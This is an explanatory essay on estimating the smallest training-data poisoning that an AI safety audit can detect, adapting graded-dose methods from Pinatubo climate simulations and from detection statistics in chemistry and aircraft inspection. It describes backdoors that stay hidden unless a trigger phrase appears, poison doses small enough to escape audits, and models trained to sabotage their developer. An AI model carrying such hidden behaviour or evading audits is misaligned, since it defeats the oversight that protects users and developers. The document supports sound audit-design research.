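# The smallest training-data intervention a safety audit can detect: what graded-forcing studies in climate science can teach

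## The question and the concepts it needs

A safety audit systematically examines a language model for hidden or harmful behaviour. Its detection limit is the smallest intervention in the model's training data that it would find with a stated high probability, such as 95%. The intervention may be a few dozen examples that an attacker secretly added to a training set, or a round of extra training that someone inside the company never disclosed. Climate scientists face a similar problem when they ask how large a volcanic eruption must be before its cooling stands out from ordinary weather. They answer it by simulating one eruption at many sizes. The question here is whether the same kind of study would work for audits.

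Developers already rely on audits. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model lists alignment audits (examinations for dangerous goals) among its safeguards, along with internal monitoring and security controls. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the company's pre-release audit would catch a saboteur. They trained models to sabotage Anthropic without concealing it, and had the auditors examine these models alongside harmless ones. Because the test used only full-strength sabotage training, it does not show how much weaker the training could have been before the auditors missed the sabotage.

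Without that knowledge, a clean result is hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten models from a supplier contains a planted behaviour, and that an audit wrongly flags 5% of the models that contain none. If the audit catches 95% of the planted cases, a clean result lowers the probability of a planted behaviour from 10% to about 0.6%. If it catches only 10% of them, a clean result lowers the probability only to 9.5%. The same audit could catch 95% of cases when the attacker added 500 examples and 10% when the attacker added 20, so a clean result would be strong evidence against the larger intervention but very weak evidence against the smaller one.

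In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) consider a related audit, which checks whether a model saw the questions of a public test (a benchmark) during training. They likewise argue that a null result is informative only to the extent that the audit could have detected an effect. They estimated that ability by planting advantages of known size in their own data and counting how often the audit detected them. This practice is uncommon. According to *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), none of the methods it surveys for judging a whole dataset specifies how much contamination the audit could detect.

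*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by counting failures. If auditors find 4 failures and know that they catch one in five, they can estimate that the model has 20. If they do not know their catch rate, 4 is only a minimum, and the model may be less aligned than it looks. If they find no failures, the estimate is zero at every catch rate, so they also need to know which failures the audit would have caught.

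### The climate example and its vocabulary

Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, erupted on 15 June 1991 and left about 10 teragrams (10 million tonnes) of sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere. In *Entropy-based feature selection for capturing impacts in Earth system models*, Watkins, Bertagna and colleagues (2024) simulated the eruption at several sizes, from 0 to 15 teragrams of sulphur dioxide, and kept its date, location and injection height the same. They counted cooling as visible when a 99% confidence interval for the temperature difference excluded zero. Cooling in the northern temperate zone was visible at 5 teragrams but not at 3.

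The sulphur dioxide in this example is a forcing, which is an outside influence that pushes a system away from its undisturbed state. The gas turns into sulphate particles, which cool the surface by scattering sunlight. The dose is the mass of sulphur dioxide. A dose series is a set of experiments that differ only in the dose and include one with a dose of zero. Climate scientists call the zero-dose run the counterfactual, because it simulates the years after June 1991 as they would have been without the eruption.

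Temperatures fluctuate even without any forcing, and this fluctuation is called internal variability. The tropical Pacific warms and cools every few years in the cycle known as El Niño, and one winter differs from the next. A small eruption can be hard to detect because it may cool a region by less than the region's temperature would have changed on its own.

To measure the wandering, modellers run the same simulation repeatedly from very slightly different starting states, producing a set of runs called an ensemble. In *Conditional pathways-based climate attribution*, Wentland, Weylandt and colleagues made fifteen runs for each eruption size, randomly changing the starting temperatures by amounts close to the smallest the computer can represent. The atmosphere is chaotic, so these tiny differences grow until each run has its own weather. The scatter among runs with the same dose measures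 internal variability, and averaging the runs makes the response to the forcing clearer. The average of nine independent runs, for instance, has a third of the scatter of a single run.

Observers of the real climate, however, have only one record, in which signal and noise are mixed, as Climate Change AI's *Detection and attribution of anthropogenic climate change* points out. An outside auditor with a single finished model is in much the same position.

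The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Annex VII* (2021), a glossary from the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines detection as showing that the climate has changed in some defined statistical sense, without giving a reason for the change. The probability that internal variability alone produced the change must be small, for example "<10%". Watkins and colleagues' 99% interval is much stricter. The investigator chooses the cutoff, or decision threshold, and this choice affects the detection limit. A stricter cutoff produces fewer false alarms but misses more small eruptions.

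Attribution is the further step of establishing what caused a detected change. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) warns in so many words that detection does not imply attribution. The difference is easiest to see in the standard climate method, which Wentland and colleagues set out before proposing their own. The investigator models the observed record as

observed record = β × simulated response to the forcing + noise

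and estimates the scale factor β with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes 0, the investigator has detected the forcing's effect. If it also includes 1, the observed change matches the simulated response in size, and the investigator attributes the change to that forcing. An interval from 0.6 to 1.3 passes both tests. An interval from 0.2 to 0.7 passes only the test for detection: something that resembles the expected response is there, but it is too weak to be the response that the simulation predicts.

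### Language models, poisoned data and audits

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights example by example so that the model assigns a higher probability to the word that actually follows. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, often to make the model follow instructions or do a particular job.

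Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as the poisoner wants. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) fine-tuned each poisoned model on 1,000 harmless examples, 50 from each of 20 tasks, plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones (1.0%, 2.9% or 4.8% of the training set). It also trained clean models, which received no poison. Some were trained only on ordinary instructions and responses, while others also received examples from the attacked task, with the original responses unchanged, to test whether extra training on that task alone would cause a false alarm.

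This is close to a dose series, with doses of 0, 10, 30 and 50 examples. The counterpart of an ensemble would be a group of models trained on identical data with different random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Models trained with different seeds differ from one another, and this variation corresponds to internal variability. Opoku and Banahene followed this logic when they validated their audit. They trained each of their conditions under ten seeds and treated the whole training run as the unit of analysis, because one model's answers are all affected by the same chance elements of its training.

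A reference model is a copy of the model from before the suspected intervention. With one, an auditor can look for what has changed, which is usually easier than judging a model on its own. A developer can keep earlier copies of its own models, but a customer who downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger may have no trustworthy copy to compare it with.

Audits also differ in what the auditors may look at. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access:

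- Black-box access lets the auditor choose inputs and study the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities the model computes or some of its activations (the intermediate numbers that arise as it processes a text).
- White-box access opens the full system, including weights and activations, and allows the auditor to fine-tune it.
- Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including the training data.

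The levels can combine, so an auditor may have access to the training data but not the weights, or the reverse. Casper and colleagues conclude that interpreting an audit properly requires knowing its access and methods. The same must hold for a detection limit, because it describes an audit with a particular kind of access and a particular number of queries and working hours, rather than the model alone.

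Measuring what an audit misses requires knowing what was there to find. Researchers therefore train models with a known planted behaviour, which they call model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. Anthropic trained one with a hidden objective and gave it to four teams of researchers as a blind test. The techniques used included analysis of the training data, tools for reading the model's internals, and behavioural tests. *AuditBench* (2026) extends the idea to a range of hidden behaviours and varies how well the models withstand direct questioning. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), the auditor is an AI agent that looks for a planted bias with black-box and white-box tools. All of these studies supply known cases for scoring an audit, but finding a detection limit also requires the known cases to come in graded sizes.

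### Three questions with three detection limits

"Would the audit find it?" is ambiguous, because there are at least three things to find:

1. Has the model changed at all?
2. Has its behaviour become harmful?
3. Which data caused the change?

Change seems the easiest of these to establish. An auditor who has the weights of both the model and its reference copy can usually tell that further training took place, even on a single example, because some of the weights differ. But legitimate fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the auditor needs to compare the model with the spread among models that received only the declared training. The auditor can claim a detection only if the intervention pushes the model outside that spread.

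Whether an intervention is detectable is a separate question from whether it is harmful. Opoku and Banahene describe a small model, Phi-3-mini, that assigned higher probabilities to answers when test questions appeared in their published wording, but scored the same on reworded versions. (The difference in probabilities was modest and would not be statistically significant after correcting for the ten comparisons they ran.) A test based on probabilities can flag such a model while a test based on answers passes it, and both results can be correct. The opposite case, in which an audit misses a harmful change, is more worrying. A poisoner may install a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. An auditor who never types the phrase will see ordinary answers, even if the harm is severe. The detection limit for harm therefore depends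 on the amount of poison, the auditor's prompts, and where the auditor sets the threshold between acceptable and bad answers.

Attribution means tracing a change in a model to the data that caused it, and it requires the auditor to rule out other explanations. Opoku and Banahene admit that a positive result on their exact test could mean either that the model had already seen a question or that the reworded version happened to be harder. *Localize-and-Detect* includes clean models with extra training on the attacked task to rule out one such alternative. An investigator with access to the training data can also read it. This can reveal a single suspicious example too weak to have changed the model, in which case the investigator has found poison but has no change to attribute to it.

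So the same fine-tuning run can have three limits. In an invented example, an auditor comparing internal states with those of the reference model might reliably notice 20 poisoned examples, an auditor reading answers might need 100 before harmful answers were frequent enough to stand out, and an investigator trying to identify which of five data suppliers was responsible might need 300. With a backdoor or an open training set, the order could easily reverse. Similarly, in the climate simulations of Watkins and colleagues, the haze of particles stands out from the noise far more clearly than the surface cooling it causes, so "the smallest visible eruption" has to be defined for a particular variable and region.

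The comparison is between study designs and doesn't require a language model to resemble an atmosphere. The design is to vary the dose, hold everything else fixed, include a dose of zero, repeat the runs to measure the noise, and choose the cutoff before looking at the results. The analogy gives no evidence that this design carries over to training data, which is a hypothesis that only experiments on models can support. Those experiments have to establish that repeated training runs give a usable measure of noise, and that more poison makes detection more likely in some regular way. They also have to account for the fact that poisoned examples, unlike teragrams of sulphur dioxide, are not interchangeable. Two examples can differ enormously in their effect, and an attacker can choose the ones an audit is least likely to detect.

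## How a detection limit is calculated

To calculate a detection limit, an auditor needs to know how much the audit's score varies among unpoisoned models and how much each unit of dose raises the score. Chemists worked out how to combine the two to detect traces of a substance in a sample. NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, a short history from the US measurement institute, credits the method to a paper Lloyd Currie published in 1968.

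Currie found that chemists used the term "detection limit" for different quantities. He applied eight published definitions to a single measurement, a ten-minute count of a radioactive source, and the resulting limits differed by a factor of nearly 1,000. Some of the definitions had no sound statistical basis. To fix this, Currie separated the rule for judging one result from the description of what the method can do.

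### The decision threshold and the detection limit

Suppose that an audit gives every model a score, and that the scores of clean models follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s. The auditor is willing to flag 5% of clean models by mistake. A normally distributed score lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time, so

decision threshold = 1.645s

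Now suppose that each unit of dose raises the expected score by b and leaves the scatter unchanged. Models with dose d then have an average score of bd. For the audit to catch 95% of them, that average has to lie another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold, so that only 5% of scores fall short:

bd = 1.645s + 1.645s = 3.29s

detection limit = 3.29s / b

In a hypothetical case, each poisoned training example raises the score by 0.05s. A model with 33 poisoned examples has an expected score almost exactly at the threshold (1.645 / 0.05 = 32.9), so the audit catches it half the time. A model must have 66 poisoned examples for the audit to catch it 95% of the time.

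| Poisoned examples | Expected score | Chance that the audit flags the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.5s | 13% |
| 20 | 1.0s | 26% |
| 33 | 1.65s | 50% |
| 50 | 2.5s | 80% |
| 66 | 3.3s | 95% |
| 100 | 5.0s | over 99.9% |

The threshold is easy to confuse with the detection limit. A rule once common in spectroscopy set both at three standard deviations of the blank (a sample with none of the substance in it). The rule gives very few false alarms, but it misses half of the samples that contain exactly the stated limit. An auditor would make the same mistake by advertising a limit of 33 poisoned examples because one model with 33 crossed the threshold.

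The detection limit depends on the error rates the auditor accepts. If the auditor tolerates only 1% false positives, the threshold rises to 2.33s and the detection limit to 3.97s, or 80 poisoned examples. The same trade-off occurs in real audits. In *Localize-and-Detect*, a threshold high enough to avoid flagging any of the 30 clean models in one set left 27 correct reports, while lower thresholds produced as many as 72 correct reports but also more false alarms.

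Currie also defined a higher level, the determination limit, above which a method can measure an amount and not just detect it. This level is usually set where the standard deviation is 10% of the amount, which here is 10s, or 200 poisoned examples. At 66 examples, the audit would nearly always detect the poisoning, but its score would have a standard deviation equivalent to 20 examples, so it could not reliably tell 50 examples from 80.

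### Effects, doses and power

A test's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size when the effect is present. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that the test detects with a stated power. In the example, the minimum detectable effect at 95% power is a change of 3.29s in the score. Dividing this by b converts it into a dose, which is the detection limit. A very precise audit may therefore have a small minimum detectable effect but a poor detection limit, if poisoned examples barely change the score it uses.

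Many fields accept 80% power. This lowers the multiplier from 3.29 to 2.49, which reduces the limit for the same audit on the same models from 66 examples to 50. Published limits are comparable only if they were calculated with the same power and false-positive rate.

An auditor can lower the limit by reducing the noise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recounts an example in which sampling more responses to each question cut the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%, with the same model and questions. But Jarmak points out that extra responses average out only the variation between responses. If half the variance in the audit score comes from differences between training runs, even an unlimited number of responses would lower the limit only from 66 examples to 47.

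### Noise that has to be estimated

The calculation so far assumes that the auditor knows the clean average and the scatter exactly. Currie called this case the "well-known" blank and gave separate figures for a paired comparison of one blank with one sample. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 1.41s, so the threshold becomes 2.33s and the detection limit 4.65s. With a single clean model for comparison, the auditor's detection limit is about 93 poisoned examples. Averaging ten clean models lowers it to 69.

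The estimate of s is a bigger worry because five clean models are too few to make it precise. To keep false positives at 5%, the threshold has to rise from 1.645 to 2.13 times the estimate. The true detection limit could then be as high as 9.65 times the estimate (a 95% upper bound), or 193 poisoned examples in this case.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, ran into this difficulty when testing whether language models that train on their own answers learn to solve new mathematics problems. One rule counted a problem as newly solved if the original model had failed all 128 attempts and the later model succeeded at least twice. To measure false alarms, they applied the rule to repeated evaluations of the same unchanged model. The first comparison produced no false alarms on 25 problems, but over 110 comparisons the false-alarm rate was 5.8%, and it reached 13.6% in the worst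 one.

They then asked how many evaluations of the unchanged model would have been enough. With four, the estimated rate ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four they chose. It took nine for the estimate to stay within two percentage points of the value from all eleven. These evaluations all used one model, so they took far less compute than repeated training runs would. A poisoning audit also needs the scatter between separately trained clean models, and I see no reason to expect that fewer than nine models would be enough.

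### Fitting a detection curve to a dose series

The formula also assumes that the noise is normally distributed and that the score rises in proportion to the dose, and both assumptions may fail for poisoned models. A dose series avoids them by measuring the detection probability directly. Engineers who inspect aircraft for cracks have a well-tested procedure for this. The US Department of Defense's inspection handbook, *MIL-HDBK-1823A* (2009), describes how to have inspectors examine specimens with cracks of known size and then relate the chance of detection to crack size.

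For an audit, the investigator would train several models at each dose, fix the decision threshold, run the same audit on every model and record which ones it flags. The next step is to fit a smooth curve to these hits and misses. A common choice is the logistic curve,

p(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βd))

where p(d) is the probability of detection at dose d. The investigator picks the values of α and β that make the observed hits and misses most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. Setting p(d) to 0.95 and solving gives the detection limit, (2.94 − α) / β. With α = −3 and β = 0.09, the curve starts at 4.7% for clean models, passes 50% at 33 examples and reaches 95% at 66, almost exactly as in the earlier calculation.

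A fitted curve uses every observation to estimate every point on it, but it requires assuming the curve's shape. The alternative is to calculate the fraction caught at each dose separately. Statistical Engineering's *How hit/miss models work* explains that this wastes data when flaws come in many sizes, because narrow size groups contain few observations and wide ones combine flaws of different sizes.

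The 95% point needs a confidence interval. Suppose the investigator trains 60 models, ten at each of six doses from 0 to 75 examples, and the curve above is the true one. The estimated limit would have a standard error of about 9 examples, and a rough 95% interval would run from 49 to 83 examples. For hit-or-miss data, the handbook recommends a method based on likelihood ratios, because the share of its intervals that contain the true value is closer to the stated confidence level than with a simple plus-or-minus interval like this one.

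A cautious investigator would quote the upper end of the confidence interval for the detection limit. According to the Department of Defense handbook, the purpose of a crack-detection study is to find the largest crack that an inspection can miss, not the smallest it can find. The customary figure is therefore the upper 95% confidence bound on the crack size that inspectors detect 90% of the time.

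Annis notes in *Influence of sample characteristics on probability of detection curves* that the handbook's minimum for hit-or-miss results is also 60 targets. The minimum for graded scores is 40, because a score shows how far a target lies from the threshold as well as which side it is on. In an audit study, each target is a separately trained model, so 60 audits of one model would not meet the minimum.

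A fitted curve can mislead, as two real cases in the handbook show. In one, an average curve fitted to the combined results from four engine disks described none of them. An audit study that pooled several kinds of poison could go wrong in the same way. In the other, a symmetric curve put some inspectors' 90% point at more than an inch, although they had found all 12 flaws longer than about 0.15 inches, because their many hits on tiny flaws had flattened the curve. ASTM (2023), which publishes engineering standards, adds that detecting a flaw of one size does not guarantee detecting a larger one, so the investigator has to check that detection rises steadily with dose.

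### When detection levels off below 95%

Some detection curves never reach 95%. Suppose a backdoor responds only to a trigger phrase, and the auditor's prompts include that phrase in 70% of audits. Above a certain dose, the backdoor works every time the phrase appears, so adding more poison can't raise the detection rate above 70%, and no 95% detection limit exists.

Noise that grows with the signal can have a similar effect. Suppose the standard deviation of the score is s at a dose of zero and rises by k for every unit by which the poison raises the expected score. The detection limit becomes

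3.29s / (b × (1 − 1.645k))

A small k raises the multiplier only slightly, from 3.29 to 3.52 at k = 0.04. Once k reaches about 0.61, the formula has no solution, because the scatter then grows too fast for the average to rise far enough above it. At k = 0.8, the detection rate levels off at 89%, however high the average rises.

An ordinary logistic curve can't represent a detection rate that levels off below 100%, because the curve always rises toward 100%. Fitted to data that level off at 70%, it will place the 95% point at a large dose that nobody tested. The Department of Defense handbook describes a curve with an extra parameter for cases in which false signals keep the detection probability above zero even for the smallest flaws. It notes that a similar curve works when the probability has a ceiling below 100%. The investigator keeps the extra parameter only if it improves the fit by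 more than chance would explain.

To find a ceiling, the dose series has to extend well past the point where the curve flattens. If the audit catches 14 of 20 models at the highest dose, the 95% confidence interval for the detection probability at that dose is 46% to 88%, which excludes the 95% detection target. The auditor should then report that the audit has no 95% detection limit within the tested range, and give the estimated ceiling and the dose that reaches a lower probability, such as 50%. To raise the ceiling, the auditor has to change the audit, for instance by trying more prompts.

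### Counting rare behaviour

Many audits produce no graded score. The auditor sends prompts and counts harmful answers, often finding none. If each trial independently produces the behaviour with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 trials, this gives an upper bound of 9.5%. A model that misbehaves in one of every eleven answers on average would still have about a 6% chance of passing a 30-prompt test with no failures. For a larger number of trials n, the bound is close to 3/n.

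Solving the same equation for n gives the number of trials needed to see a behaviour at least once with 95% probability:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

An audit needs 2,995 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 answers. The same arithmetic applies to false positives. An audit that flags none of 30 clean models could still have a false-positive rate as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below 5% at the same confidence takes at least 59 clean models with no false alarms.

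The number 59 comes up again when an investigator wants to verify detection at a single dose. AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, a guide to aircraft inspection, gives this single-dose test as the alternative to fitting a curve. If the true detection probability were 95%, the audit would catch all 59 models only 4.8% of the time, so a perfect record shows at least 95% detection with 95% confidence. With one miss, the same claim requires 93 models. The test is hard to pass, because even an audit that catches 99% of models would miss at least one of 59 about 45% of the time. The result also applies only to the dose tested, whereas a curve fitted to a similar number of models describes the whole range.

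All of these figures assume independent trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that test prompts often come in families written from one template, and that a model tends to treat the members of a family alike. With ten prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, a test needs about 1.9 times as many prompts, so 2,995 becomes roughly 5,700. Repeated answers to one prompt cause the same problem. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each, so, as Kaur observes, readers cannot work out the rate per response, which is what matters to users. Unstable scoring adds further errors. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) shows that AI judges sometimes change their verdicts when only the wording of the safety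 policy changes.

An auditor with access to a model's internals can use fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations to make harmful answers more common and sampled from this unsafe version. They weighted each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version gives an answer 1,000 times as often, the answer counts for one thousandth. The weighted average estimates the original model's rate of harm.

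With 500 samples, the method could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, plain sampling would find nothing in 500 attempts 95% of the time. Across the tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. But it works on one prompt at a time, so it is little help to an auditor who has not guessed a backdoor's trigger.

### Comparing two models and bounding one

Auditors who have a reference model often ask whether harm has become more or less frequent. For rare behaviour, answering this question takes far more data than putting an upper bound on one model's rate, as Kaur's July 2026 power analysis shows for eight widely used safety test suites. For each suite, the analysis simulated 8,000 comparisons between a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and one that gives them to 0.5%. Each simulation drew the two counts of harmful answers at random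 and applied a standard one-sided test for a difference, with a 5% false-positive rate. The power was the share of simulations in which the test found the difference.

It ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 harmful requests, reached 22.6%. The reason is easy to see from the expected counts. On AdvBench the worse model would give about 5.2 harmful answers and the better one 2.6, while the difference between the counts has a standard deviation of about 2.8. For 80% power, Kaur calculates that each model would have to answer about 3,679 prompts. The usual formula agrees:

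n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 3,680

The two numbers in the first bracket set the false-positive rate and the power, as in Currie's calculation. The number for power is 0.842 instead of Currie's 1.645 because the target power is 80% rather than 95%.

Bounding one model's rate of harmful answers takes far fewer prompts than comparing two models. If the true rate is 1%, a test of 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of finding no harmful answers, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large. If a model gives no harmful answers on AdvBench, its rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. So a suite can be large enough to rule out a 1% rate of harm but far too small to show that a new model is twice as safe as the old one. For rarer harms, such a suite is too small for either task. A model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would give no harmful answers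 on AdvBench 59% of the time.

These figures reflect the suites' sizes more than their quality. The harm rates are assumed, and the suites do not all measure the same thing. XSTest's 250 prompts, for example, are safe requests that a model should not refuse. The bounds apply only to prompts like those in the test.

Small comparisons can produce false findings as well as miss real ones. In a test with ten prompts, Xu and colleagues saw what looked like a ten-point fall in a model's refusals after it trained on its own answers. A test with 50 prompts did not confirm the fall, but three repeats of the refusal test gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, so the team concluded only that any real change was smaller than about 11 points.

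Interpreting a clean result also requires knowing the audit's catch rate. Developers often build the models needed to measure it but, according to Kaur, almost never report it. A dose series would measure the catch rate at every dose, along with the false-positive rate at a dose of zero. In the invented example, a clean model is 19 times as likely to pass the audit as a model with 66 poisoned examples, but only 1.3 times as likely as one with 20.

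## Climate simulations with graded eruption sizes

The detection curves in the previous section use invented numbers. A real dose series exists for the Pinatubo eruption, and its published results are detailed enough to calculate a detection limit.

### The Pinatubo dose series

Wentland and colleagues, most of them at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, analysed simulations of the eruption at eight sizes: 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 13 and 15 teragrams (Tg) of sulphur dioxide. The 10 Tg runs represent the real eruption. There were fifteen runs at each size, or 120 in total, each covering June 1991 to December 1998.

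Every run began with the El Niño cycle and the winds high above the equator as they were in June 1991. Because of this shared start, the runs differ less than runs that began from unrelated states for about a year, and just as much after that.

To isolate the effect of the eruption, the team averaged the fifteen runs without an eruption and subtracted this average from every run, including those fifteen. This leaves only internal variability in the runs without an eruption, and internal variability plus the effect of the eruption in the others.

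They then averaged the results over three regions (the globe, the Northern Hemisphere and North America, all excluding the polar areas) and three periods. The longest period was the three years from June 1991, by the end of which the average temperature for every eruption size had returned to the normal range. The shorter ones were the winter (January to March) and summer (June to August) of 1992. Each run therefore has one temperature change for each region and period, much as each model in an audit study would have one score.

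### Fingerprint regression

Fingerprint regression, the standard climate method from the first section, estimates a scale factor for the simulated response, which is called the fingerprint. The interval for the scale factor must exclude 0 for detection and must also include 1 for attribution.

To measure how often this works, Wentland and colleagues needed records of eruptions of known size, so they used their own simulations. They treated one of the fifteen 10 Tg runs as the observed record, built the fingerprint from the other fourteen, and repeated the analysis for each run. When the only candidates were a 10 Tg eruption and no eruption, about 75% of the runs passed both tests on global temperature over three years. This figure is rough because eleven successes in fifteen are compatible with a true rate from 45% to 92%.

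Adding the 7 Tg eruption as a third candidate lowered the success rate to below 25%. In a version that used both temperature and radiation, the 7 Tg eruption passed the tests more often than the true 10 Tg one.

The two fingerprints have nearly the same shape. Suppose a 7 Tg eruption cools the same months as a 10 Tg eruption, but by 0.7 times as much. The record of a 10 Tg eruption then matches the 10 Tg fingerprint multiplied by 1, the 7 Tg fingerprint multiplied by 1.43, and any number of mixtures of the two. Because all of these fit equally well in the regression, the confidence intervals become very wide and small variations in weather determine the result.

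Fingerprint regression works best for causes that leave different patterns, such as greenhouse gases and industrial haze. An auditor could perhaps use it to separate two kinds of poison that change a model's behaviour in different ways. It would be poor at distinguishing 70 poisoned examples from 100 of the same kind. That requires a method that treats dose as a quantity on a scale rather than treating each dose as a separate cause.

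### The likelihood-ratio test

Wentland and colleagues propose a method of this kind. It compares how well two doses explain the same observation. In its simplest form, with temperature alone, it has five steps:

1. Fit a straight line to the temperature changes of the individual runs as a function of dose. The team left out the 10 Tg runs, because their average was to serve as the observation. For global temperature over three years, the line falls by 0.0157 °C per Tg.
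2. Measure how widely the runs scatter around the line.
3. For each dose, take the temperature change on the line as the expected value and the scatter as the spread of a normal distribution around it. The height of this distribution at the observed temperature change is the likelihood of the dose.
4. Divide the likelihood of 10 Tg by the likelihood of a rival dose, such as 7 Tg, and take the logarithm. A large value favours 10 Tg.
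5. Draw a million random temperature changes from the rival dose's distribution and calculate the same ratio for each. The p-value is the share of these ratios that are at least as large as the observed one.

A small p-value means that the rival dose would rarely produce such strong evidence for 10 Tg, so the investigator can reject the rival dose. The million draws come from the fitted line, so they need no further climate simulations.

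With global temperature over three years, the p-value was 0.001 for a rival dose of 0, 0.022 for 3 Tg, 0.097 for 5 Tg and 0.278 for 7 Tg. For the larger rival doses, it was 0.061 for 13 Tg and 0.012 for 15 Tg. At a 5% cutoff, the temperature record is therefore enough to show that an eruption took place, but not to rule out 5, 7 or 13 Tg.

The figure for 7 Tg slightly overstates the difficulty. The p-values imply that the 10 Tg runs cooled on average only as much as the line predicts for about 8.7 Tg, a gap small enough to be due to chance. If their average had fallen exactly on the line, the p-value for 7 Tg would have been about 0.14, still well above the threshold for rejection.

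### Adding an intermediate variable

Because the eruption cools the surface by way of sunlight, Wentland and colleagues added a second observation, the net solar radiation at the top of the atmosphere. The likelihood of a dose becomes a product of two factors:

likelihood of dose = P(radiation | dose) × P(temperature | dose and radiation)

The vertical bar means "given". The team estimated the first factor from a line relating radiation to dose, and the second from a regression of temperature on both dose and radiation. The rest of the test is unchanged. For global averages over three years, the p-value for comparing 7 Tg with 10 Tg fell from 0.278 to 0.000014.

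Including radiation makes the test more sensitive, partly because radiation follows the dose closely. The dose accounts for 98% of the variance in radiation among the runs, but only 79% of the variance in temperature. Radiation also explains some of the noise in temperature, and including it in the regression reduces the unexplained variance in temperature by 44%. The second factor allows for cases where a run is cooler because it happens to absorb less sunlight than others with the same dose.

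Most of the improvement seems to come from radiation alone. The published fit implies that each teragram shifts radiation by about 1.4 standard deviations of its noise, so 7 and 10 Tg lie about 4.3 standard deviations apart. A test that ignored temperature would give a p-value of about 0.00001.

In North America in winter, for example, the dose explains only 0.5% of the variance in temperature, and temperature alone gives a p-value of 0.445 against no eruption. Adding radiation lowers the p-value to 0.0005. The combined test shows convincingly that there was an eruption, but it doesn't show that the eruption changed North American winter temperatures.

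Signals nearer the source are often clearer. In the 10 Tg runs that Watkins and colleagues analysed, the average effect in the northern temperate zone reached 25 times its standard error for haze and 27 times for sunlight at the ground, but only 6 times for surface temperature. For a similar reason, *Spatio-temporal Multivariate Cluster Evolution Analysis for Detecting and Tracking Climate Impacts* (Davis, Carlson and colleagues, 2024) tests its detection method on stratospheric temperature, which varies much less than surface temperature.

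A 2010 guidance paper for the IPCC, however, argued that attribution through a chain of intermediate causes can be no stronger than its weakest link. Wentland and colleagues reply that this assumes sulphur dioxide affects temperature only through radiation. In their regressions, the dose still helps to predict temperature after they account for radiation, perhaps because of changes in water vapour or in how much light the surface reflects. Their reply seems right for this test, which uses the radiation measurement as separate evidence. The 2010 warning still applies to an investigator who has only the temperature record and must infer the earlier steps in the chain.

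Adding an intermediate variable does not always produce a statistically significant result. For North America over three years, it lowered the p-value for the 7 Tg eruption from 0.302 to 0.014, but for the 13 Tg eruption only from 0.346 to 0.123. Wentland and colleagues also warn that adding variables without a good scientific reason can lead to overfitting, in which the regression fits chance features of the particular runs.

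### A detection limit from the published results

The detection limit below is calculated from Wentland and colleagues' p-values for temperature alone. They do not report one themselves.

With a single variable and the same scatter at every dose, each p-value is the area in the tail of a normal distribution. It can therefore be converted into the distance, in standard deviations of the noise, between the observation and the temperature expected at the rival dose. For global temperature over three years, the distances are 3.07 for 0 Tg, 2.72 for 1 Tg, 2.01 for 3 Tg, 1.30 for 5 Tg and 0.59 for 7 Tg. They shrink by about 0.355 for each additional teragram, which is the amount by which one teragram shifts the temperature. The formula from the previous section then gives

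dose at the decision threshold = 1.645 / 0.355 = 4.6 Tg

detection limit = 3.29 / 0.355 = 9.3 Tg

These figures are based on a 5% false-positive rate and a required detection rate of 95%. Pinatubo, at 10 Tg, was barely above the limit. An eruption of its size would be detectable in a single global temperature record 97% of the time, compared with 80% for a 7 Tg eruption and 28% for a 3 Tg eruption.

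If each teragram shifts the temperature by 0.355 standard deviations, the dose should explain about 78% of the variance among the runs, which is close to the 79% in the published regression. The fit uses 105 runs, so the limit has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 11 Tg.

The same calculation works for the other regions and periods:

| Region | Period | Shift per Tg, in standard deviations | Dose at the threshold (Tg) | 95% detection limit (Tg) |
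|---|---|---|---|---|
| Globe | Three years | 0.355 | 4.6 | 9.3 |
| Globe | Summer 1992 | 0.365 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Globe | Winter 1992 | 0.157 | 10.5 | 21 |
| Northern Hemisphere | Three years | 0.367 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
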